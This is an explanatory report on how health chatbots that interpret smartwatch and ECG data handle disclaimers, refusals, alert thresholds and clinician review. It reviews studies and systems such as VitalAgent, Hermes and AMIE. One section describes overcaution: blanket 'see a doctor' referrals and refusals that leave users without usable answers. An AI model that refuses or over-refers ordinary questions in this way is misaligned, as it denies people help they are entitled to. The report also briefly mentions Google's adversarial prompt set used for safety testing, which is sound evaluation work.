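Without a human reviewer, a health app can still advise users to see a doctor, show a disclaimer, decline a question, word its answer cautiously or run automated checks before anything reaches the user. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on people, and VitalAgent and Hermes, two systems that check wearable alerts, have had no clinical trial.

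### How often models add disclaimers

An app can show a fixed disclaimer on a consent screen or under the chat box, whatever the user asks. A model can also include a disclaimer in its answer, and its training and instructions determine when it does.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models included medical disclaimers in their answers. They sent 500 medical questions based on common online searches and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. An answer counted only if the model explicitly stated its limits, for example that it was an AI and not qualified to give medical advice. On the questions, the rate fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok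 3 included no disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin, which would put the 2025 average near 10%. The drop is clearer within one company's models. OpenAI's GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms in May 2024 and to none in November.

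These rates exclude sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician", which makes a big difference. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025. They found that 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional, and the more urgent cases got more urgent advice. Grok 3, one of the four models, explicitly referred the person to a professional in 89% of its answers. Models from 2025 had apparently almost stopped describing their own limits but still referred people to doctors.

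The rates also depend heavily on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about low back pain but in only 28% (14 of 50) of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 60% to 97% of answers about hip X-rays, so the rate for images is not always low. If answers about ECGs follow the pattern in the first study, someone who uploads a picture of a strip is less likely to get a disclaimer than someone who types a question.

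Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) tested whether they do, using ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful, so the lack of a disclaimer was not a good reason to think an answer was safe.

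### Whether disclaimers change behaviour

The strongest evidence for disclaimers comes from a 2020 experiment with voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people ask four simulated assistants about medication. Every answer would have been harmful to follow. People were much more likely to say they would contact a physician when the assistant told them not to act on the advice without talking to one first.

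That disclaimer named a specific action, and the listener could not scroll past it. It may also have worked partly because the researchers asked people straight afterwards what they would do, so some may have just repeated the instruction. Nobody observed their behaviour at home.

Bickmore and colleagues also varied whether the assistant repeated the question back correctly. People were somewhat more likely to say they would follow the harmful advice when it did, although the statistical evidence was weak. A health chatbot that accurately quotes someone's heart rate before misinterpreting it could have a similar effect.

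Written disclaimers have had less consistent results. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Participants tended to rate the chatbots as confident even when the wording was tentative, so adding "may" or "possibly" might do little. Of the participants, 27% accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain as accurate. The experiment can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the answers differed in other ways and everyone read them in the same order.

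Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found no significant effect of a disclaimer's position or prominence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the content more. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.40 out of 5 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, which shows that self-reports on this subject can be unreliable.

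Highlighting important text doesn't seem to correct misplaced trust either. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (2026), it failed to do so among people who had come to depend on the AI, even when the researchers increased the number of highlights from three to six.

### "Not a diagnosis" next to a verdict

A disclaimer is hardest to make effective when it accompanies a detailed personal result. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* (Boxall, 2026) describes Blood Pressure Trends, which produces a monthly report and may warn the wearer of high blood pressure. According to the small print, the feature is for general wellness and not intended to diagnose any condition. Similarly, ChatGPT gave Fowler's heart health an F, although OpenAI says its health features are not for diagnosis.

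Every user sees the same disclaimer with every result, but the warning is about one person's body this month, so most readers will presumably act on the warning. The disclaimer may help the company legally, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the warning is right. Adding a disclaimer to an unsupported grade doesn't make it better supported, so the app should have withheld the grade.

A screening result can justify a proper test without establishing a disease. In that case, the app could replace the general notice with information that helps the reader judge how much weight to give the result. For Apple's hypertension alert, it could tell a 25-year-old that about half of people under 30 who get the alert don't have high blood pressure, and that measurements with an arm cuff would help settle the question.

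### When to decline, ask or escalate

Language models don't always refuse health questions that the available data can't answer. ChatGPT and Claude refused to predict when Fowler would die but agreed to grade his heart health, although the data couldn't support either answer. A model that refuses only when a topic sounds dangerous will still answer ordinary-sounding requests that it can't answer reliably.

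What the model should do depends on what the reading could change:

| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Chest pain, fainting or severe trouble breathing | Send the person to emergency care at once, whatever the watch shows |
| An odd reading in someone who feels well | Ask for a repeat at rest, or a measurement with a better instrument |
| A clear change with several possible causes | Describe the change, state that the cause is unknown and ask about likely ones |
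| A request for a grade that has no agreed standard or depends on an unreliable metric | Decline the grade, explain why and report what the data do support |

The first row has to take priority because a repeat reading uses up time that someone with chest pain may not have, and a normal result on a watch would not rule out a heart attack.

Instructions to stay within the data reduced overreach in the audit of student records, though much less for some models than for others. The content of the answer matters more than cautious phrasing. If the wearer in the earlier example week asks whether the higher resting heart rate at the weekend is a problem, a good answer could be:

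> Your resting heart rate was 58 or 59 from Monday to Wednesday and 66 or 67 at the weekend. The watch recorded nothing on Thursday or Friday. The rise is probably real, because it is larger than the usual error of a watch worn overnight and appears on two days in a row. Illness, alcohol, poor sleep, hot weather and some medicines can all cause a rise like this, but I can't tell from the readings which of them did, if any. It's also unclear when the rise began and why there is a gap. Have you felt ill, started a new medicine or changed watches? It would help to keep wearing the watch for the next few nights. If the rate stays up for more than a week or two without an explanation, or you feel unwell, you should contact a doctor. If you have chest pain, faint or have trouble breathing, you need emergency help now, whatever the watch shows.

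The first paragraph contains only observations, which the wearer can check in the app. The second contains one inference, that the rise is real. The rise is about 14%, and Dial and colleagues found overnight errors of 3% or less for resting heart rate. The third lists what is unknown, and the wearer's reply could overturn the inference. Fowler's resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, so "yes, I changed watches on Friday" would make a measurement error much more likely.

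The limit of a week or two is a judgement, and a clinician might choose a different one. The answer is also long enough that some people will stop reading after the first paragraph. If the wearer had mentioned chest pain, the model should have put the emergency advice first and left the rest for later.

### VitalAgent's fixed rules

VitalAgent uses fixed software to decide when a language model may comment on an ECG. The software treats atrial fibrillation as confirmed after the ECG model gives three strong positives in a row, and a simpler set of rules can also check the spacing of the beats. The system calls the language model only if there is something to assess, such as an irregular rhythm or a heart rate below 50 or above 100 beats per minute. It then reuses the language model's decision until the situation changes or 200 seconds pass.

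The language model can raise the urgency of an alert, which may send the user another notification. It can't cancel an alert that the fixed rules have produced or declare atrial fibrillation that the rules haven't found. This prevents the model from talking the user out of a correct alert, but also from removing false alarms.

Zhu and colleagues tested four versions on 90.2 hours of existing recordings from 69 people, which contained 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation:

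| Version | Episodes with a new alert | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Beat-spacing rules | 24 | 4.1 |
| ECG model | 12 | 0.2 |
| ECG model and rules | 12 | 3.4 |
| ECG model, rules and language model | 15 | 3.9 |

Adding the language model produced alerts for three more episodes, but also roughly 39 more false alerts over the whole test. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it had no clear net benefit. Even the version with the fewest false alerts would produce about five false alerts a day if someone wore the device continuously, although the rate could be quite different in ordinary wearers.

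The ECG model detected atrial fibrillation at some point in all 47 episodes, but the rules for reducing repeated and doubtful alerts prevented a new alert in 35 of them. In 21 of those, the system had confirmed the condition but sent no new alert because an earlier one was still open. The other 14 never met the rule of three strong positives in a row, mostly because they lasted less than 30 seconds.

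VitalAgent also checks its work when it answers questions. When the researchers deliberately replaced half of the critical tool results with failures, accuracy was 70% with the check and 65% without it. When all the tools worked, the check made no real difference. In about three-quarters of VitalAgent's wrong answers, the tools had run successfully, and a check for broken tools can't catch those errors.

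All of this evidence comes from old recordings. Nobody received the alerts, so the test can't show whether people would have understood them, ignored them or gone to a doctor.

### Hermes and questions about an existing alert

*Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a layer that can suppress an alert to avoid a false alarm. The layer starts only after another system has flagged a possible problem. It asks the user up to five questions about that problem and never proposes a different condition. The questions come from a prepared list, and the language model only rewrites them in natural language.

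Software then checks that the rewritten question keeps the important symptom words and avoids phrases such as "You have", "Take" and "definitely". If the question fails, Hermes uses the prepared wording. These phrase checks are easy to understand but crude. "This sounds like a migraine" contains none of those three phrases, while a simple search for "you have" would reject one of Hermes's prepared questions, which begins "If you have any head discomfort".

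Each answer multiplies the estimated odds that the alert is correct by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer if the person has the condition, divided by its probability if they don't. Chakraborty tested Hermes on migraine alerts, and one morning's questions went like this:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimated probability of migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Low heart-rate variability overnight, plus the person's history | – | 45% |
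| No visual disturbances | 0.5 | 29% |
| Light is bothersome | 3.2 | 57% |
| Mild throbbing at the left temple | 4.1 | 84% |

Hermes alerts the user above 70%, suppresses the alert below 20% and otherwise asks another question. That morning it sent an alert at 11:23, and the participant logged a migraine at 13:02. But she had reported a throbbing temple before the alert, so she learned little from it.

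The test involved only this one woman, for 60 days. The original wearable rule produced 47 alerts, of which 29 were false. Hermes cut the false alerts to two, but it also suppressed the alerts for two of the 18 real migraines. In one case, she fell asleep before answering all the questions. In the other, she truthfully answered "no" to five questions about symptoms, and the migraine began five hours later. An early warning is most valuable before symptoms start, but that is also when questions about symptoms are least able to confirm it.

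Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The results list 16 alerts from Hermes, but 16 correct alerts and two false ones make 18. They give a specificity of 88%, but suppressing 27 of 29 false alerts would make it 93%. It is also uncertain how much the language model contributed, because a fixed set of five questions suppressed 20 of the 29 false alerts and kept 15 of the 18 real ones.

Hermes would be a poor fit for atrial fibrillation without major changes. More than half of the cases in the watch group of the EQUAL trial caused no symptoms, so a person could answer "no" to every question and still need treatment. Chakraborty suggests sending unresolved heart alerts to a clinician instead of suppressing them. But several "no" answers could lower the estimate below 20%, and Hermes would then treat the alert as resolved.

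### Google's evaluation framework

Checks on each answer can't show how safe a product is overall. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) presents the SHARP framework, which stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. It also describes how Google evaluated the experimental Fitbit assistant Insights explorer and its later version, Ask Coach.

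Fifteen physicians and scientists judged safety by assuming that the user believed the answer and acted on it. They rated the severity and likelihood of harm, then combined the two into an overall rating from innocuous to severely harmful. This assumption is good because the developer then gets no credit for a disclaimer that users may ignore. But a refusal gives users little to act on, so it could easily count as innocuous even when the person needed urgent advice.

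Other raters without clinical training judged qualities such as helpfulness and tone. Detailed written guidelines raised their agreement from 0.05 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google also built automated raters, some of them language models, to check more answers than people could. A separate set of 19,490 prompts was designed to provoke unsafe output on topics such as hate, harassment and sexual content, which is a different kind of risk from that of an honest question about a misread heart rate.

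Google then released Insights explorer in stages, and 13,300 volunteers used it over five months. The release revealed problems that earlier tests had missed, including that some users didn't know what to ask. Winslow and colleagues explain how Google looked for harm but don't report how many answers the clinicians rated as harmful.

### Presenting body data

How an interface presents a reading can make the same inference seem more or less certain. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, argue that sensor data create an "illusion of objectivity", because people regard a measurement as more factual than a chatbot's opinion. Users can then mistake an inference such as "You are stressed" for something the watch measured.

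Lee and Calvo set out five choices for designers: how much data to show, when to show it, whether to ask a question or give an instruction, how confident to sound, and how easily users can correct the result. Timing matters because an unexpected alert may arrive while someone is busy or already anxious. The alert can make them more anxious, which raises their heart rate further and may trigger another alert. They therefore suggest daily or weekly summaries for small changes and real-time alerts only for higher risks.

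One proposed message for a raised heart rate is "heightened arousal detected", followed by a question about exercise, meetings or anxiety. Asking this question is clearly better than telling users they are stressed. But "heightened arousal" is still an interpretation, since a fever can also raise the heart rate. "Your heart rate is higher than usual" would be more accurate.

Their other main proposal is that the interface show fewer numbers and use gentler wording when it detects that the user may be anxious. This could interrupt the loop, but the app would have to infer anxiety from some of the same ambiguous signals. If it mistook an illness for anxiety, it would tone down a warning the person needed.

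Letting users correct a result is easier to defend. A delete button would have let Bhatia stop the daily questions about an imaginary supplement routine. Corrections need limits, though, because a person who dismisses a real heart rhythm problem as stress shouldn't be able to switch off every later alert about it. Lee and Calvo did not test any of these ideas on users.

### The cost of excess caution

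If nearly every answer ends by telling people to see a doctor, that advice doesn't help them decide whether to go. In the study by Reis and colleagues, 77 of the 227 questions were of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough at first, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still sent most of these people to a professional. Distinguishing "see a doctor" from "go now" does help, but people who have learned to skip the last paragraph may miss the difference.

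Even trained professionals ignore warnings that appear too often. Chakraborty cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, such as those about drug interactions. A referral can also fail to help because clinicians may not trust wearable data. Boxall showed wearable readings to doctors, nurses and a paramedic over several appointments, and all of them dismissed the data as unreliable. They ran their own tests and found nothing wrong.

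Refusals also have drawbacks. Users of Google's Insights explorer were often frustrated when it couldn't answer questions about some of their data, so Ask Coach was designed to explain why it couldn't answer and suggest something it could do. A person told only "I can't discuss medical topics" may give up or try a chatbot that will answer anything.

How cautious a model should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that a problem is real, an alert has the lower expected cost when

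p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed problem)

For migraine, Chakraborty weights a false alarm at 5 and a missed attack at 3, so a warning is justified only when the probability of an attack is above about 63%. If a missed heart attack were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the threshold would be 1%, and it would be right to send 100 people to hospital to find one heart attack. A standard disclaimer or referral on every answer applies the same level of caution to both cases.

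The formula works only if the probability is reasonably accurate, and a chatbot's stated confidence may not be. The formula also treats each alert separately. If false alarms lead someone to ignore the next warning, the harm is greater than the inconvenience of one wasted trip.

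## Review by clinicians

Automated checks can detect that a tool failed or that an answer contains a forbidden phrase. They are much worse at recognising that a reasonable exercise plan would be dangerous for one particular person. A doctor or nurse who knows that person's history might notice. Clinician review means that a qualified health professional checks the model's output before, while or after the user receives it. There are four main ways to arrange it:

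| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | Who decides | Errors that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A draft answer and whatever the app supplies with it | The clinician, for every answer | Wrong drafts that look right, and faults in data the clinician doesn't see |
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | The chatbot, unless the clinician interrupts | Errors the user reads before the clinician reacts, and questions the chatbot never asks |
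| Review of flagged cases | Only the cases that software picks out | The clinician for flagged cases, the software for the rest | Every problem that doesn't trigger a flag |
| Review at a visit | Whatever the person brings or remembers | The person at first, then the person and the clinician together | Anything the person does beforehand, and all errors in advice to people who never go |

Google has tested both approval by doctors before release and live supervision by doctors with AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot. Neither test used wearable data, so the results can't show how often a doctor would catch a misread heart rate.

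### Approval before release

In 2025, Google built g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that withholds individual advice until a physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines individual advice as any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the person. g-AMIE interviews the patient, and a second agent checks each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

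After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. The physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. The physician remains responsible for the decision.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases played by actors. Twenty early-career physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. They sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. A separate panel of physicians rated the combined work of interviewer and reviewer favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, 35.0% of the physicians' and 43.3% of the other clinicians'. The comparison probably underrates the human interviewers, because doctors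 normally discuss diagnoses during an interview and these had not been trained to hold back.

The evidence that the review itself improved g-AMIE's work is much weaker. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of its diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Some of the reductions may reflect the panel's preferences, since reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which the panel may have wanted to read. Reviewers also made some clearly useful changes, such as adding urgent tests and correcting details that g-AMIE had made up.

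A reviewer can correct a false statement by checking the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show which questions the chatbot should have asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group, but the reviewing physician would have had to think of questions about the rest unprompted. In interviews, the physicians also said they wanted easier ways to contact the patient.

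Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. The physicians still found it tiring, which Vedadi and colleagues attribute partly to the length of the notes.

Wearable data would add errors that reviewers can't detect from a transcript. In the earlier example week, a draft based only on weekly averages might tell the wearer that their resting heart rate had risen by four beats per minute. A physician who saw the same averages would approve the sentence, and would need the daily values to find the larger rise and the two-day gap.

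Some companies already have clinicians review their chatbots' work. At K Health, a US virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, but a clinician reads the transcript and handles the patient's care. A physician must approve every prescription. Alan, a telehealth platform, assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot Mo. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation, so a patient may apparently read a bad reply minutes before the doctor corrects it. Mo also excludes high-risk conversations.

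### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

The best evidence from real patients comes from a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), the AI system AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. Ninety-eight of the patients attended their appointment.

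A physician watched every chat through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- the patient seemed in immediate danger of harming themselves or someone else
- the conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

Nobody stopped a chat, but the supervising physicians stepped in with remarks three times. They asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. However, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

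The absence of stops is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the chats were free of errors. The supervisor had less reason to interrupt because they spoke to each patient straight after the chat and could correct mistakes then. Even if the true rate were one stop in 33 chats, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Even so, two of the three remarks concerned possible emergencies.

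The study had no comparison group of similar patients who skipped AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE made care better or worse. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of the treatment plans rated AMIE's about as safe as the clinic doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. However, the clinic doctors had received AMIE's transcript. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to read it, the doctor said the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

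The doctor at the appointment could have served as a second check, but often hadn't been able to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Doctors reported this in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, and they returned no survey for the other 38 visits.

The arrangement also took a great deal of physician time, because one doctor watched each entire chat and another saw the patient later. Brodeur and colleagues describe it as resource-intensive and suggest that it could be a gold standard for safety oversight. It is realistic for research, but a consumer app with millions of users could hardly copy it. Schaekermann announced in October 2026 that The Lancet had published the study.

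### Automation bias

Review works only if the clinician disagrees with the model's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this disagreement less likely.

Research on ECG software, which predates language models, shows that doctors don't always catch a computer's errors. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues reported that doctors in training agreed with wrong computer readings more often when they saw the readings than when they interpreted the same ECGs without them. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* found similar errors in ordinary practice, among 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two rhythms. The software was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of the wrong readings, and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately.

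Some of the Swedish doctors might have made the same mistake unaided. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* cites research that found major errors in up to 33% of ECG interpretations, so a reviewer without automation bias would still miss some problems.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

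Language models can make physicians more accurate, but they can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right alone and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice only 64.6% of the time.

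These figures give a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer might miss. Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly. Physicians working alone would answer about 71 of them correctly, but only about 46 after seeing the model's answers. Reviewers would therefore miss about 54 errors instead of 29. The real number could differ considerably, because questions the model gets wrong may also be harder for physicians, and approving a draft is a different task from answering a question.

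A supporting citation made physicians more likely to accept both good and bad advice. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without, and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without. The answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole gap. Other kinds of explanation don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

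When AI advice leads clinicians into error, time pressure may make the error larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 cases, correcting an error in 29 and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Wrong switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

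A trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot with notes on patients who hadn't, and could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But most of those assessments were presumably reasonable, so we can learn little from the comparison about what doctors did with the wrong ones.

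*AI Consilium* describes two randomised trials in which doctors working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. If the same were true of wearable advice, clinician review would add expense without improving accuracy. It is probably not true of ECGs. Most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases and structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, and language models handle written findings well. But the general models in the Göttingen test missed nearly all the cases of atrial fibrillation, so a doctor who reads the trace could add a lot, provided the app shows it to them.

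### What a reviewer needs to see

If an app sends the reviewer only a label and the language model's paragraph, the reviewer can check whether the paragraph follows from the label, but not whether the label is right. To check the label, they need the original signal, an indication of its quality, the times when the device recorded nothing, and the make of the device. If a PPG-based alert suggests atrial fibrillation, the reviewer also has to request an ECG to confirm it.

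Clinicians also need the person's history. *CARDIOLOGENT* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) points out that an episode of atrial fibrillation may matter little in a healthy 40-year-old, while one that looks identical on the ECG would justify blood thinners for an elderly woman with high blood pressure.

One example shows why a reviewer needs both the patient's history and the ECG. An 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes had a recording with many extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported atrial fibrillation, which the recording did not show, and based a treatment plan on it. A reviewer would have needed the ECG to catch the mistake, because the plan seemed sensible given the man's history. At his age and with his conditions, he would need blood thinners if he had atrial fibrillation.

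Oh and colleagues designed a system, CARDIOLOGENT, to make such checks easier. It measures features of the signal with conventional software, cites guidelines or published research for its recommendations, and has another agent check that the citations support them. It outperformed the general models they tested, although the recordings came from patients in surgery, not from wearables. The citations would help a careful reviewer, but the experiment with 46 physicians suggests that they can also persuade people who never open them.

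That risk might be lower if the reviewer read the strip before seeing the model's answer. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. An app could therefore ask for the doctor's reading first and probably keep much of the benefit, though the doctor would need more time per case.

Some clinicians instead trust the machine too little. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study, found that most clinicians did not trust computer readings of ECGs, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore them. One recalled an ECG on which the machine had printed a warning of a major heart attack, although the clinician could see no sign of one. The doctors, nurses and paramedic who saw Boxall's wearable data similarly dismissed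 it.

Distrust of a watch's alerts protects against false alarms but can also lead a doctor to reject a correct alert. A doctor who ignores the watch may send the patient home after a normal ECG in the clinic, but that result doesn't disprove an alert from two days earlier. The watch's ECG recording may be the only one of the episode, and a doctor can interpret it without trusting the watch's own label.

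### How many reviewers an app would need

The number of full-time reviewers depends on how many cases they read and how long each one takes:

reviewers = (users × reviews per user per week × minutes per review) / (60 × 40)

For an app with a million users, with each reviewer spending all of a 40-hour week on cases, the formula gives:

| What clinicians review | Minutes each | Hours a week | Reviewers |
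|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users, flagged each week | 5 | 833 | 21 |
| 2.9% of users, flagged each week | 5 | 2,442 | 61 |
| Every user's daily summary | 1 | 116,667 | 2,917 |
| One live ten-minute chat per user each week | 10 | 166,667 | 4,167 |

If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour, reviewing the 1% would cost about $4 per user a year, which a subscription could easily cover. Reviewing every daily summary would cost about $600. Both figures would rise with holidays, night shifts and sudden surges, such as a heatwave that raises many people's heart rates on the same day.

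Even a flag rate of 1% is hard to achieve. The screening test from the earlier example, applied once a week to a million people at 1% prevalence, would flag 29,300 of them, about two-thirds wrongly (second row of the table). VitalAgent's lowest false-alert rate was 0.2 an hour. At that rate, a million people wearing the device day and night would generate enough false alerts to occupy 70,000 reviewers, although ordinary wearers might trigger far fewer.

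Clinicians who see the ECG can rule out many of these false alarms, as they did in the EQUAL trial and the Japanese study of home monitors.

Clinicians who review only the cases that software flags can't catch the problems it misses in the rest. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* discusses a proposal that physicians should read only the ECGs that software classifies as abnormal, which would save time but increase the risk of error. The same study found 28 ECGs in which the software had missed a problem with the heart's electrical conduction. Under the proposal, physicians would not have read any of these that the software classified as normal.

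A company has an incentive to raise the threshold for a flag, since this can halve its reviewing costs, even though the service will miss more cases. The service may also appear to have improved, because reviewers will see fewer false alarms and none of the additional missed cases.

A review queue also adds delay. The EQUAL team read ECGs within 24 hours. That is reasonable for an irregular rhythm in someone who feels well, but someone with chest pain shouldn't wait for a reviewer at all.

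### When the patient brings the advice to a visit

Clinicians do not routinely check the answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Health Coach give. The first professional to see the advice is often a doctor the person already planned to visit. Jeffries (2026) reports in *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* that Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai, two large US health systems, are adapting to patients who arrive with diagnoses and questions from a chatbot.

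*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that chatbots could add a third party to the relationship between doctor and patient. The doctor has to mediate between the medical evidence, the patient's wishes and the chatbot's account, usually without a direct connection to the chatbot. By the time of the visit, the patient may have believed that account for weeks.

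One example is a patient with type 2 diabetes whose chatbot suggests more insulin based on glucose sensor data. The patient's specialist advises against it because of recent episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that the sensor data don't include. Both recommendations seem credible to the patient. The specialist can explain the missing episodes, but would find it much harder to work out what other information the chatbot lacked. If a second app gives the patient different advice, the specialist has to explain that too.

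Reviewing a chatbot's advice can take up much of a short appointment. Xie and colleagues worry that patients who bring detailed AI summaries could get more of a doctor's attention than those who can't afford the devices or don't know how to use them. They propose that clinics record which chatbot produced the advice, when, and from what data, and examine riskier advice more closely. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested it, and keeping the extra records would also take time.

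Patients can also arrive better prepared. Doctors in the Boston study said people who had talked to AMIE told a clearer story and left more of the visit for discussion. But AMIE had a defined task, and the doctor received its transcript. Someone who used a consumer chatbot may bring a screenshot of one answer without the question that led to it.

The greatest weakness of clinician review is that many people never bring the advice to a clinician. Boxall cites a UK poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had looked at wearable data and not understood it. More than 60% had searched online for answers, but only 28% had consulted a medical professional. Review can also come too late, for example when a person has already stopped a medicine because a chatbot's answer gave it as the cause of a slow pulse.

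### Whether low-risk advice needs a reviewer

Clinician review is probably not worthwhile for much wearable advice. Someone who asks whether to go for a run after a bad night's sleep wants an answer before the run, and advice to take it easy is unlikely to hurt them. Checking every daily summary for a million users would occupy about 2,900 clinicians who could otherwise treat patients. They would also spend most of the day approving harmless text, which would make it harder to notice the rare dangerous sentence.

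Xie and colleagues classify general education, sleep and fitness support, and preparation for appointments as low-risk. Advice about medication, diagnosis or whether to seek care is riskier. An app could answer low-risk questions directly and use clinicians to review only the riskier ones.

The topic alone doesn't determine the risk. Advice to do a hard training session is ordinary for most people but dangerous for someone with a serious heart condition. A conversation that starts with sleep can also turn to whether to skip a heart medicine that causes tiredness. The app would have to assess each reply using the information it has about the person, but people often don't mention the relevant illness.

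A company could measure how often this sorting fails by having a clinician read a random sample of unflagged answers. At five minutes each, one full-time reviewer could read 480 a week. If 1% of unflagged answers contained a serious error, the sample would include about five a week, enough to reveal the problem quickly. If the rate were one in 10,000, the reviewer would find one about every five months, and users would receive many more in the meantime.

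## Medical-device rules and legal liability

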